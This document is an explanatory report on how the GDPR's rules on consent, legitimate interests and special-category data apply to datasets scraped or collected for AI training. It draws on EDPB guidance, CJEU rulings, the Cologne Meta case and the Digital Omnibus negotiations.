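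Curators of popular datasets rarely document consent. In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first published in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. Of the 38 that related to people, only two included any information about consent, one on Hugging Face and the other on OpenML. None of the 23 on Kaggle and the UC Irvine repository did.

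The researchers read only the web page from which users download each dataset, so they would have missed a consent form described in an accompanying paper. Two other audits checked more sources and still found little about consent. *TEDI* (Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers, websites and datasheets for 114 datasets that include human voices. It used a generous standard, giving a dataset credit for consent if its documentation met any one of nine indicators. Even so, it concluded that curators had "largely ignored" privacy and consent, and found both topics conspicuously absent from the documentation of scraped datasets and of those derived from older collections. Datasets that researchers recorded themselves or crowdsourced did better on ethical questions generally.

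Xiang and colleagues compared 27 image datasets that researchers have used to test computer vision for bias. Only four came with a statement that the collectors had obtained consent. Two of these, Casual Conversations v2 and the Chicago Face Database, included no details of how consent was obtained.

These figures measure documentation, so the true share of datasets with valid consent could be higher. But undocumented consent is of little use to a developer who must prove consent under Article 7.

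Some curators record whether people consented. The Pile is a large text collection for training language models, assembled from many smaller ones. According to the *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022), nobody notified the individuals concerned, and the extent of consent "varies by dataset", so a user who wants to rely on consent would have to check each component. *Healthsheet* (2022), which adapts the datasheet to medical data, gives a clearer answer for MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. The project obtained a waiver of individual consent on the grounds that it did not affect patients' care and that the records were deidentified, so the question about revoking consent did not apply. Later users therefore know that they need a justification other than consent.

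### Creative Commons licences and Diversity in Faces

Other curators cite copyright licences when addressing consent. *Long Code Arena* (2024), a set of tests for programming models, acknowledges in its datasheet that the researchers did not ask people for consent, but notes that they collected only material with permissive licences. Because the dataset consists of software projects and does not focus on individuals, the practical harm is likely to be small. The same reasoning has caused much more trouble when applied to photographs of faces.

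In January 2019, IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs of people, to help researchers make face recognition work equally well for everyone. IBM took the images from a larger collection of Flickr photographs that their owners had posted under Creative Commons licences, which let others copy a work on stated conditions. It then added measurements of each face, such as the distances between features, and estimates of age and gender.

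NBC News reported in March 2019 that many of the photographers did not know their pictures were in IBM's dataset. One of them, who had more than 700 pictures in it, said the people he had photographed did not know either. IBM offered to remove photographs on request, but people had no simple way to find out whether they were in the dataset.

The licences covered copyright. A photographer who applies one to a picture permits others to copy it, but the picture also contains personal data about the people in it, and under the GDPR only they, or someone entitled to act for them, can consent to the use of that data. For example, a photographer who uploads a wedding album under such a licence does not give consent on the guests' behalf.

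Even when the photographer and the subject are the same person, as in a selfie, a Creative Commons licence is hard to treat as consent under the GDPR. Anyone can use the photo under the licence, for purposes the person cannot foresee, so it is hard to call the consent specific or informed. The licence is also irrevocable for people who keep to its terms, whereas the GDPR requires that consent be revocable. The current version of the licences expressly excludes privacy rights. Xiang and colleagues nevertheless found that dataset developers commonly assume a Creative Commons licence covers privacy.

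### Public profiles and missing robots.txt files

Researchers also cite a post being public as a reason not to ask for consent. For *So-Fake* (2025), a dataset for detecting manipulated images, a team collected pictures from social media. It obtained consent from the people it recruited to label and compare images but did not ask the people in the pictures, on the grounds that the study used only public content and involved no direct interaction with account holders.

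That may explain why an ethics board would not insist on consent, but it doesn't amount to consent. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) suggests that someone who posts online may be agreeing to share the information with other users in that place and at that time. The paper considers it a stretch to treat posting as agreement to collection and distribution, because such agreement would not be specific. In its draft guidelines on scraping, the EDPB likewise says that putting personal data on a page open to everyone does not mean consenting to have it scraped for a specific purpose. It adds that some people don't know their data is online. In California, the question of consent may never arise if the post counts as "publicly available".

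A website's operator uses a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. The EDPB states that a missing or inapplicable robots.txt file "does not amount to consent", though developers sometimes treat its absence as permission. The file records the operator's wishes, and the operator is usually not the person who appears in a photograph or wrote a comment on the site. Many people who post on a forum have never heard of robots.txt and could not edit the forum's file.

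A missing file doesn't show that the operator permits scraping, either. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied CommonPool, the image dataset in which researchers had found passports and credit cards. They read the terms of service of the 50 domains that supplied the most images to its English-language part. About 60% of the images from those domains came from sites whose terms prohibit scraping. The paper concerns permission from site operators and image owners under US law, not consent under the GDPR, but it shows that a crawler that checks only one signal can miss an operator's objection. CommonPool's links also often lead to a storage server, and the curators' extraction process ignored the page on which the image appeared, so it would have missed any notice there.

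In Europe, a robots.txt restriction can affect whether users can reasonably expect their data to be scraped. The European Data Protection Board advises developers to leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping. In one of its examples, a platform blocks crawlers and states that it does not allow AI training on users' data, so its users cannot reasonably expect anyone to scrape it for that purpose. In another, an open platform has no such restrictions and warns users that others may scrape their content, so they can reasonably expect scraping. That expectation may help a developer who relies on legitimate interests, but it isn't consent.

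### Why consent rarely works for scraping

The EDPB concludes in its draft that consent would "most probably not be an applicable legal basis" for scraping. A scraper has no relationship with the people whose data it copies. To ask for their consent first, it would have to identify and find contact details for perhaps millions of people before collecting the data that might provide this information. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026. The conclusion seems unlikely to change, because rewording the draft would not remove these practical obstacles.

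Researchers can collect images with consent, but it is expensive. Xiang and colleagues at Sony AI built FHIBE, a dataset of 10,318 images of 1,981 people, to test computer vision systems for bias. Participants received forms explaining their rights and how their biometric data would be used, and the team used an image generator to paint over bystanders who had not consented. The team bought 28,703 images to produce the final set, at an average of $10.75 each, and spent roughly another $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. At $10.75 an image, 100 million photographs would cost more than $1 billion before any checks. Larger projects might pay less per image, but still far more than the cost of downloading one, which is close to zero. Consent is therefore affordable for a test set or a specialised model, but mostly not for the training data of a large general model.

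### What happens when someone withdraws

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. A laboratory that recruits volunteers through a web form can't require them to withdraw by letter. FHIBE's participants keep their payment if they withdraw; the threat of losing it would pressure them to stay. California also lets consumers withdraw at any time, with a narrow exception for printed items such as school yearbooks, and its regulations forbid unnecessary obstacles.

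Withdrawing consent affects later uses of the data, not earlier ones. Suppose a volunteer withdraws on 1 June, and consent was the laboratory's only legal basis for using her recordings. If the laboratory finished training a model in April and published an analysis in May, both the training and the publication were lawful. From 1 June, it may not use the recordings in a new training run or send them to a partner. It can't keep them in an archive either, since Article 17 normally requires deletion once no legal ground remains. If a training run is under way, the laboratory should probably remove her recordings from the rest of it. Whether it must do anything about the April model depends partly on whether the model still contains her data. The EDPB accepts that, with current techniques, developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model.

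To honour a withdrawal, the laboratory must be able to find the participant's data. If it has deleted the key linking participants to their recordings, but the voices are still recognisable, it holds personal data that it can't readily retrieve by name. Storing the key securely and separately from the recordings avoids this.

Once a dataset has been released publicly, withdrawal doesn't work in practice. The curator can delete a row from its own server and publish a new version, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Microsoft took MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of celebrities' and other people's faces, offline in 2019, after other groups had already copied and reworked it. *How Private is Private?* (2026), a comparison of methods for disguising faces, still uses one of those derivatives, and acknowledges that the original collectors of all its source datasets did not obtain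 individual consent. Xiang and colleagues found that the creators of seven of their 27 comparison datasets had revoked them, and warn that retracted datasets continue to circulate in derivative forms.

Some curators publish links or filenames instead of the images. The So-Fake team does this for pictures from X and Instagram, and also accepts removal requests. If someone deletes the original post, later users of the list shouldn't be able to download the image, but earlier users keep their copies. FHIBE's team promises to replace withdrawn images so that the official version stays complete, but this helps only if users switch to the new version.

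A consent form for releasing data publicly should explain that withdrawing consent stops the curator from distributing the data further but will not recall existing copies. If the form promises deletion "at any time" without saying this, the consent is arguably not informed.

### One dataset, three consent forms

Suppose a European university collected handwriting samples from 20,000 adults, one row each, and relied on consent. Over the years it used three forms:

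- Form A, with 8,000 signatures, covers a single study of how handwriting changes with age.
- Form B, with 7,000, covers that study and future research by researchers whom the university approves.
- Form C, with 5,000, covers everything in form B as well as public release, including for commercial use.

Since then, 150 of the people who signed form C have withdrawn completely. The university still holds the key to participants' names, so every row is personal data in its hands. Assuming that the forms were otherwise valid, it may now use these rows:

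| Form | Signed | Withdrew | Original study | Release to approved researchers | Public release, including commercial use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 |
| C | 5,000 | 150 | 4,850 | 4,850 | 4,850 |
| Total | 20,000 | 150 | 19,850 | 11,850 | 4,850 |

If the university published the whole file with the note "all participants gave consent", it would expose 15,150 people (about three-quarters of the dataset) who had not agreed to publication or had changed their minds.

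The result depends on the exact wording of the forms. If form C had mentioned only the original study and public release, the 4,850 people would not have expressly agreed to the programme for approved researchers, which might involve extra information such as age or medical history. The release to approved researchers would then contain 7,000 rows, although those researchers could still download the public file like anyone else. Form B does not mention commercial use, so if an approved researcher at a company wants to train a product on those 7,000 rows, the university should refuse unless it gets the participants' consent first.

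If the 150 people withdrew before publication, their rows never leave the university. If they withdrew after the university had published a first version with all 5,000 rows, that publication was lawful when it happened, but the university must replace it with a version of 4,850 rows. It must also remove the 150 rows from its working files and from the next release to approved researchers, though anyone who kept the first version still has those rows.

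Form C justifies the university's decision to publish, but it doesn't automatically give every company that downloads the file a legal basis under the GDPR, since the form could not name them all. Each downloader that the GDPR covers has to establish its own legal basis.

To publish more than 4,850 rows, the university could ask the 15,000 people who signed forms A and B to agree to form C. It would have to treat anyone who did not reply as having refused.

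## Training without consent under the GDPR

Developers who cannot ask for consent usually rely on legitimate interests, the legal basis in Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR. To use this basis, a developer must have a legitimate interest, need the personal data to pursue it, and check that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it. The developer should carry out this assessment before it starts processing the data and keep a written record.

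The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains how the test applies to AI models. Ireland's data protection authority had requested the opinion because national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's draft scraping guidelines of July 2026 apply the same test to private organisations that collect data from other people's websites. The guidelines do not cover platforms that train on their own users' posts, as Meta did in the best-known court case.

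### A lawful, specific and real interest

An interest is the benefit that the developer, or someone else, hopes to gain from using the data. It must be lawful, clearly and precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB gives three examples that could qualify: developing a chatbot to assist users, building a system to detect fraud, and improving the detection of threats to a computer network.

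In October 2024 the CJEU accepted that a commercial interest can be legitimate as long as it isn't contrary to law, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. A developer therefore doesn't have to show that its model serves the public. Its interest would not be legitimate if it were building something illegal, such as a manipulative system that the EU's AI Act prohibits. It would probably also fail this test if it collected profiles only because they might be useful one day.

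Developers of general-purpose models can't list every future use, so the EDPB recommends that they describe the objective of the development, including whether it is commercial, public or for scientific research, and whether the model is for internal or external use. Most developers should be able to do this. But a vague objective such as "advancing AI" makes the next step difficult, because nobody can tell how much personal data it requires.

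### Whether the developer needs the data

The second step is to determine whether using the data would achieve the purpose and whether a less intrusive method would too. If a model trained without personal data would achieve the purpose, the personal data isn't necessary.

Suppose a company plans to copy an entire DIY forum to build an assistant that answers questions about home repairs. It needs the repair explanations, such as how to bleed a radiator, but not the members' profile pages, their home towns or the off-topic board where some of them discuss their divorces. The EDPB would expect the company to set precise collection criteria before the scrape and filter out categories of data it doesn't need, such as bank or location data. During the scrape, software can remove phone numbers and social security numbers by recognising their format.

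The company could also replace usernames with placeholders. The EDPB suggests swapping real names and email addresses for fake ones, and considers this particularly suitable for language models, which often don't need the real details. This would work well enough for the repair assistant, but not for a model that has to answer questions about politicians.

A company could also use synthetic data, such as artificially generated customer-service chats, instead of scraping real ones. However, the software that generates them has often been trained on real conversations, so the question of legal basis may simply arise earlier, when that software is trained.

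Under the draft guidelines, the alternative must be "equally effective", and the 2024 opinion uses similar wording. By that standard, a developer can reject almost any alternative by showing that real data produces a slightly better model. But in a footnote, the opinion also cites an adviser to the CJEU in a 2008 case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals. He argued that the alternative need only perform adequately, even if it is not the most effective one. His view did not bind the court, but a regulator could use it against a developer that rejects an alternative for being slightly less accurate.

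Neither document sets a maximum size for a dataset. The EDPB accepts that developers may train on large volumes of data if they need them. A developer that has trained a small test model on filtered data and measured how much worse it performs will have a better argument than one that only asserts that more data is better.

### Weighing the two sides

The third step, the balancing test, is the hardest to predict. It weighs the developer's interest, and any benefits to the public or to the people in the dataset, against those people's interests, such as keeping control of their data. The EDPB also warns that mass scraping could make people censor themselves online, that a model connected to a search tool could help unmask anonymous writers, and that models can generate deepfakes.

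The seriousness of these concerns depends on the type of data, the scale of the collection and the likelihood of harm. Location and financial data raise more serious concerns than a comment about radiators. Personal data is also difficult to remove from a trained model, which counts against the developer.

Article 6(1)(f) mentions children specifically. The EDPB wants developers to exclude sites that mainly minors use. In a 2023 judgment on Meta, the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that it could override users' interests given the scale of Meta's data use, especially if the user was a child. Excluding children's accounts and websites doesn't remove all children's data, since parents post many pictures of their children.

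### What people can reasonably expect

Under Recital 47 of the GDPR, one consideration is whether people can reasonably expect "at the time and in the context of the collection" that their data will be used for a given purpose. A developer can't create that expectation just by adding a line about AI training to its privacy policy, though the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats the information people received as one factor in what they can expect.

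People who have made their own data visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to use it. An article on an open blog is more public than a post that a social network shows only to some people. But the EDPB rejects the idea that people now expect every kind of scraping by every company. Expectations also depend on whether the person is a public figure or a minor, and whether they know their data is online.

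The EDPB treats the two platforms mentioned earlier differently because their users have different expectations. The open platform warns users about scraping, while the other blocks crawlers and tells users that it does not allow AI training on their data.

The notice to users probably matters more here than the robots.txt file, because the EDPB considers people less likely to expect scraping if they know the site blocks it.

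Expectations are only one factor in the balancing test, so it could still favor the open platform's users. The example also concerns people who upload their own data. If a user posts a video of a colleague at an office party, the platform's notice doesn't show what the colleague expects.

The draft suggests leaving out personal data that is visible only to people who have logged in, as well as some data that is technically open, if people can't be considered reasonably aware that it is open. For example, a social network might give a scraper timestamps or access statistics that an ordinary visitor never sees.

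### Safeguards beyond the legal minimum

If the balance is against the developer, it can try to change the result by adding safeguards. Measures that the GDPR requires anyway don't count. The EDPB lists several that might:

- leaving a reasonable period between collecting the data and training on it, so that people have time to object;
- letting people opt out before training without giving a reason;
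- deleting data on request even where the GDPR does not require it;
- keeping a list of people who do not want their data collected from particular sites;
- publishing more about the datasets and collection criteria than the law demands.

The opt-out goes further than the ordinary right to object in Article 21, which requires people to object on grounds relating to their particular situation and lets the developer refuse if it has compelling grounds that override their interests. A weakness of an opt-out list for scraping is that people have to know the company exists, then give it enough information to recognise them.

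The minimum expected of scrapers appears to be rising. In 2024 the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt among the extra safeguards that might help a scraper, unless the necessity test already required it. The 2026 draft moves it to data minimisation, which is compulsory, and drops it from the list of extra safeguards. If the final version keeps this change, honouring robots.txt may no longer count in a developer's favour as an extra safeguard.

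### A voice generator and a text model

The draft contains one example that fails the test and one that generally passes. In the first, an organisation collects many publicly available voice recordings to develop and sell a voice generator. It takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse. The EDPB concludes that the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interests.

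In the second example, an organisation is developing a text generator. It uses only freely accessible sources in which people have "manifestly" made the content public, and excludes copyrighted material unless the rights holders have left it open to text and data mining. It limits memorisation, restricts problematic outputs, helps people exercise their rights where it can re-identify them, and names its sources in a public privacy policy. Under these conditions, the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

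Both organisations use public data, so public availability can't explain the different results. The voice generator could help a fraudster imitate someone, and its developer has done nothing to prevent this. The example doesn't settle whether safeguards could change the result for the voice generator, but a developer that blocked the cloning of real people's voices and protected its recordings could at least argue that they should.

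The text model is a narrow precedent because it involves content that people made public themselves. A general crawl of the web also picks up news reports about defendants, reviews that name a waiter, and posts about former partners, which the people described did not make public. A company that trains on such a crawl does not fit the example, though it could still pass the test on its own facts.

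### The Cologne ruling on Meta

In 2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 European countries, and Meta paused the plan at the Irish authority's request. In April 2025, four months after the EDPB's opinion, Meta said it would go ahead. It gave users an objection form and excluded private messages. The training was due to start on 27 May.

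The consumer association of the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on personal data without consent. On 23 May 2025 the court refused an urgent injunction. After a summary examination, it found that Meta could rely on legitimate interests.

The judges accepted that developing AI was a legitimate purpose. They also accepted that Meta had no equally effective and less intrusive way to achieve it, because training requires large amounts of data that no one could realistically anonymise in full.

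In balancing the interests, the court relied on the limits Meta had set. Meta would use only public posts, which search engines could also find, and would remove direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. It had announced its plans in 2024 and notified users. Anyone who disagreed could object or make their posts private. The court recognised that the data would include sensitive information and information about children and other third parties, but did not think this changed the result.

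The association had also invoked the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data from different services. The court found no such combination, because Meta was not linking a person's Facebook data to their Instagram data.

The association objected that people who had posted on Facebook years earlier could not have expected this use, and that Meta could hardly remove their data from a trained model. It wanted Meta to ask for consent. noyb, which was not a party to the case, made a similar demand. It argued that Meta could simply ask its users, and that even if only a minority agreed, they would supply enough text for a model to learn European languages. It also pointed out that the CJEU had already refused to let Meta rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, and saw no reason to treat AI more leniently.

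noyb's point about asking users is a serious challenge on necessity. Scrapers can't contact the people whose data they copy, but Meta can show each of its users a question. Whether posts from volunteers would work as well is partly an empirical matter, because people who agree may differ from those who don't. The objection about third parties is also strong. Someone without a Facebook account may appear in hundreds of friends' posts, and can't make any of them private.

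The ruling is limited because the court made it in urgent proceedings, without a full trial, and German law allowed no appeal. The court's reasoning also depended on Meta having notified its own users and given them a form to object. A company that scrapes other people's sites usually can't do either in the same way, so it can't assume that a court would also rule in its favor.

The Irish regulator had already decided not to block the training, and Hamburg's data protection commissioner dropped an urgent procedure against Meta after the Cologne judgment. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected another application for an injunction, from the Dutch foundation SOMI. It found that the case was not urgent because SOMI had waited too long, so its decision adds no support for the Cologne court's view of the GDPR. Only the CJEU can settle for the whole EU whether that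 view is correct.

### From Article 88c to Article 88 bis

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would add an Article 88c to the GDPR stating that legitimate interests can justify processing personal data to develop and operate AI systems and models. Developers still could not rely on this basis if people's interests override their own, and it would not apply where another law requires consent. They would also have to provide safeguards, including an unconditional right to object.

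The EU's data protection authorities supported the idea in February 2026, provided that it came with safeguards. But the member states' governments rejected the article in their compromise draft of 15 April, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. The June draft still omitted the article, but the headline was premature. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) noted that much of what the Commission wanted had moved into recitals, which explain a law but don't bind in the same way, and into future EDPB guidance.

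Ireland took over the Council's presidency from Cyprus in July and revived the provision. It appeared in the Irish draft of 2 October and then, as Article 88 bis, in the position the Council agreed on 21 October.

EU governments disagreed until shortly before the vote about how the GDPR should treat AI training. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, and to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR does not single out particular technologies and should not start with AI. Poland, Czechia, Sweden, Denmark and, most strongly, Germany pressed for further changes to the law.

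Sources conflict on how Germany voted. noyb's *AI* (2026) states that the Council approved the AI provision "with the support of Germany", but Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Rudl's account is more specific and is probably right about the formal vote. Germany could still have supported the AI provision, Article 88 bis, because its known complaints were about other parts of the package. It wanted an impact assessment and different cookie rules, and KIberblick adds that it considered trade secrets poorly protected.

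### Whether the balancing test would survive

Under Article 88 bis, developers could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f). noyb claims that this would make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, and that companies' profits would generally override people's rights. It fears that Meta, Google and others could use everything they have collected over decades. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and the duty to take suitable measures in Article 24, but noyb considers these references redundant because both articles apply anyway.

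KIberblick, by contrast, interprets the same amendment as mainly confirming what many developers already do. Article 6(1)(f) already contains the balancing test, so a developer that relies on it would still have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned.

That seems the better reading. The GDPR already has a comparable statement in Recital 47, under which direct marketing "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest". The CJEU still found that Meta's interest in personalised advertising failed the balancing test. An article of the GDPR carries more weight than a recital, but the article the Council agreed still refers to Article 6(1)(f), including its conditions.

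noyb may still be right about the practical effect. Once the legislature has named AI as a proper use of this basis, a regulator would find it harder to decide that a typical training run fails. The Council also appears to have dropped a real protection. The Commission's version would have let people object without giving reasons, whereas Article 21 lets a company refuse in some cases.

### Sensitive and pseudonymised data in the Council's text

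The Council would also add an exception for special-category data, such as health information, that ends up in training data by accident. It would cover a developer that scrapes cooking blogs and picks up a post in which the writer mentions her diabetes, but not one that scrapes a diabetes forum for its medical content. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Developers can't yet rely on this exception, and existing law gives them much less certainty.

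The Commission had also wanted to change the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for a company that could not identify anyone from it. The Council keeps the current definition but adds Article 25a, under which pseudonymised data would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If that third party passed the data to someone who can identify those people, the GDPR would apply to the transfer. Processors would always be subject to the GDPR.

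Suppose a developer buys coded chat logs from an app company and can't trace them to anyone. Under Article 25a, the developer could train on its copy without a legal basis, but it might need one to share the logs with a partner that has the app's customer list.

The digital-rights network EDRi opposed this approach in March, when the Council was working on an earlier draft. EDRi's *Data Omnibus Analysis Council Compromise text* (2026) argues that if the status of data varies with its holder, organisations will have to keep reclassifying their datasets, which will favour large companies with more lawyers. This difficulty already exists, because the CJEU made the status of pseudonymised data depend on the holder in *EDPS v SRB*. Article 25a would largely put that ruling into the statute.

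| | GDPR today | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interests for AI | Available if the developer passes the three-step test | Article 88c would confirm it expressly | Article 88 bis would confirm it expressly |
| Right to object | Article 21, with conditions | Unconditional | Article 21 |
| Sensitive data collected by accident | No express exception for AI | New exception, with safeguards | New exception; developer must delete the data or, failing that, contain it |
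| Pseudonymised data | Status depends on the holder, under CJEU case law | Changed definition of personal data | Same definition, plus Article 25a |

### The European Parliament's position

The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can't begin until it does. The two members in charge disagree about the basic aim. Ströbele Romero quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand as ruling out any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right European People's Party, wants real deregulation and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. The two also have more than 1,500 amendments from other members to work through.

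## Handling sensitive data caught up in general collection

A developer that can rely on legitimate interests still needs a second justification for some of the data it scrapes. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of "special categories" of personal data unless one of the article's own exceptions applies. The categories are:

- data that reveals someone's race or ethnicity, political views, religion or philosophical convictions, or membership of a trade union;
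- genetic data;
- biometric data, when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely;
- data concerning health;
- data concerning a person's sex life or sexual orientation.

The exceptions to the GDPR's Article 9 prohibition on processing sensitive data include explicit consent, data that the person has "manifestly made public", uses that a law permits for reasons of substantial public interest, and some healthcare and research uses. Legitimate interests are not an exception, so the EDPB requires scrapers to have an Article 9 exception as well as a legal basis under Article 6. A developer may not train on a post about a named person's depression unless an exception covers it, however strong the developer's commercial interest. Article 9 does not cover bank details or location data, but they count against the developer in the balancing test for legitimate interests. California has its own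 list of sensitive personal information but does not prohibit the use of that information by default.

### Facts that the data reveals indirectly

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories very broadly. A Lithuanian law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission to publish most of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can often tell from that name whether the couple are of the same sex, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself. In 2022 the court held that publishing data from which people can deduce someone's sexual orientation falls under Article 9.

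The judges rejected the idea that health data needs a more direct link to the illness, because this would weaken the protection Article 9 is meant to give. The wording might suggest such a requirement, since the article refers to data "revealing" political opinions but to data "concerning" health or sex life.

In its 2023 judgment on Meta's tracking of Facebook users on other websites and apps, the CJEU held that visiting a site can reveal sensitive information even if the user enters nothing. It added that Article 9's prohibition on processing such information applies whether or not the information is correct, whether or not the company was looking for it, and whether it concerns the user or someone else. A company that scrapes training data therefore can't avoid Article 9 by showing that it wasn't looking for sensitive information.

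*Russmedia*, decided by the CJEU in December 2025, concerned an online advertisement that falsely suggested someone offered sexual services. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *When an ad reveals too much* (2025) notes that the court again treated an indirect reference as enough to make data sensitive.

These rulings bring a lot of ordinary text within Article 9. A man who mentions his husband in a hotel review reveals his sexual orientation, and a request for Ramadan recipes probably reveals the writer's religion. The CJEU has not set a precise threshold for how strong the inference must be.

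### One sensitive item in a mixed dataset

Under the 2023 judgment, when a company collects data in bulk and can't separate sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set if it contains "at least one sensitive data item" and no exception applies.

Suppose a developer scrapes 10 million forum posts, of which 200,000 reveal something about an identifiable person's health. A filter that catches 95% of those posts leaves 10,000 in the dataset. A stricter filter that catches 99% leaves 2,000, but it will probably remove more posts that reveal nothing about anyone's health, such as posts about plant diseases. Taken literally, the court's rule would make almost any large scrape of forums unlawful, however carefully the developer filtered it.

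### When a photograph of a face is biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data resulting from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms their unique identification. Under Recital 51, photographs are biometric data only when they are processed by technical means that allow unique identification or authentication. A stored portrait is therefore personal data but not biometric data, even if people who know the subject would recognise the face.

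Software can convert the portrait into a faceprint, a set of numbers that it can compare with other faces to find the same person. The faceprint is biometric data, and using it to identify the person brings it under Article 9. A developer that groups scraped photographs by person by matching faces, perhaps to train a face recogniser, would need an Article 9 exception. A developer that detects faces only to blur them normally would not, because the software locates each face without identifying the person. Training an image generator on street scenes doesn't normally involve faceprints either.

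IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset is a harder case because its facial measurements may be distinctive enough to identify someone. IBM could still argue that it never used them to identify the people pictured, but a company that later did so could not make that argument.

A photograph can also fall under Article 9 without face recognition, for example if it shows a named woman receiving chemotherapy. Skin colour is a harder case, because nearly every portrait would reveal "racial or ethnic origin" if every inference counted. Recital 51 says that photographs should not "systematically" count as special-category data, so it is reasonable to treat an ordinary portrait as outside Article 9. However, a developer that labels portraits by apparent ethnicity can hardly rely on the recital.

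### Whose act makes data "manifestly public"

Suppose Ines Keller posts under her full name on an open gardening forum: "My arthritis makes pruning hard. My friend Daniel Brandt used to help me, but he started chemotherapy in May." A developer scrapes the forum to train a general-purpose language model. Her post contains health data about herself and about Brandt, who did not write it.

The exception in Article 9(2)(e) covers data that the person concerned has manifestly made public. In the 2023 judgment, the CJEU interpreted this strictly. The exception applies to Keller's posts only if she intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the information accessible to the general public. If the forum let her choose who could see her posts, she must have knowingly chosen an unlimited audience. If it had no such setting, the site must have told her that anyone could read her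 posts, and she must then have expressly agreed to that.

Keller's sentence about her arthritis may well pass, depending on how the forum worked when she posted it. A developer that scrapes a million sites won't know how most of them worked when people posted, and the operators of an old forum may have no record of what they told its members.

The sentence about Brandt doesn't qualify for the exception, which covers only information that people make public about themselves. Keller can't waive Brandt's protection, even if she meant well and everything she wrote is true. If Brandt had written about his treatment on his own public blog, that post could qualify, but Keller's post would still be her act.

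People who speak publicly about a sensitive subject do not thereby lose protection for other data about it. In the CJEU's *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), the privacy campaigner Max Schrems had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The court held that this did not entitle Meta to use other data about his orientation, gathered from other sites and apps, for personalised advertising. Where the exception does apply, it lifts only the Article 9 prohibition, so the developer still needs a legal basis and the person may still object.

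In *Russmedia*, the CJEU (2025) required an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can show that the person described explicitly consented or that another exception applies. The marketplace must also take security measures to prevent others from copying such advertisements and publishing them unlawfully elsewhere. The Austrian law firm E+H points out that the judgment does not settle whether people who upload their own sensitive data give explicit consent, make the data manifestly public, or perhaps do neither.

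### What the EDPB borrows from a search-engine case

The EDPB accepts that scrapers often can't tell until after the scrape whether they have collected special-category data, and that some will probably remain despite their precautions. In its draft guidelines of July 2026, it addresses this problem by drawing on the CJEU's judgment in *Case C-136/17* (2019), known as *GC and Others*. Four people had asked Google to remove links that appeared when someone searched for their names. France's data protection authority refused to act against Google, and the four went to court.

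Google argued that the prohibition on sensitive data should not apply to a search engine. The CJEU disagreed, but held that the prohibition applies to Google only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", because Google is responsible for listing a page under someone's name while the publisher is responsible for the page's content. The prohibition therefore takes effect when someone asks Google to remove a link, and Google must then decide whether keeping the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information.

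The EDPB considers that this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training if four conditions are met:

- the processing has relevant similarities with what a search engine does;
- it involves special-category data only incidentally and residually, meaning that the developer doesn't want the data but some gets through its precautions;
- it is difficult or impossible for the developer to assess whether, and how far, the processing includes such data, and so to prevent its collection;
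- the developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the data from spreading.

The developer must check these conditions case by case and be able to prove that it meets them. It could meet the second for Keller's post, because a developer that scrapes a gardening forum presumably wants gardening advice. If it had scraped a cancer patients' forum to build a medical assistant, it would fail the second condition because it would have wanted the health data.

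### The measures at each stage

Before collection, the developer must set precise criteria and apply filters to keep out special-category data. It must also exclude kinds of sites that inherently contain certain sensitive data. These would not normally include the gardening forum. A filter for medical terms would probably catch the word "chemotherapy" in Keller's post, but it might have missed the post if Keller had written instead that Brandt had received bad news from the hospital.

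After collection, the developer must delete any special-category data from the dataset immediately, or as soon as it identifies the data. If Brandt finds the post and asks for its removal, he needs to give only a "plausible indication" that the data is sensitive. Quoting Keller's sentence should be enough, without a letter from his doctor.

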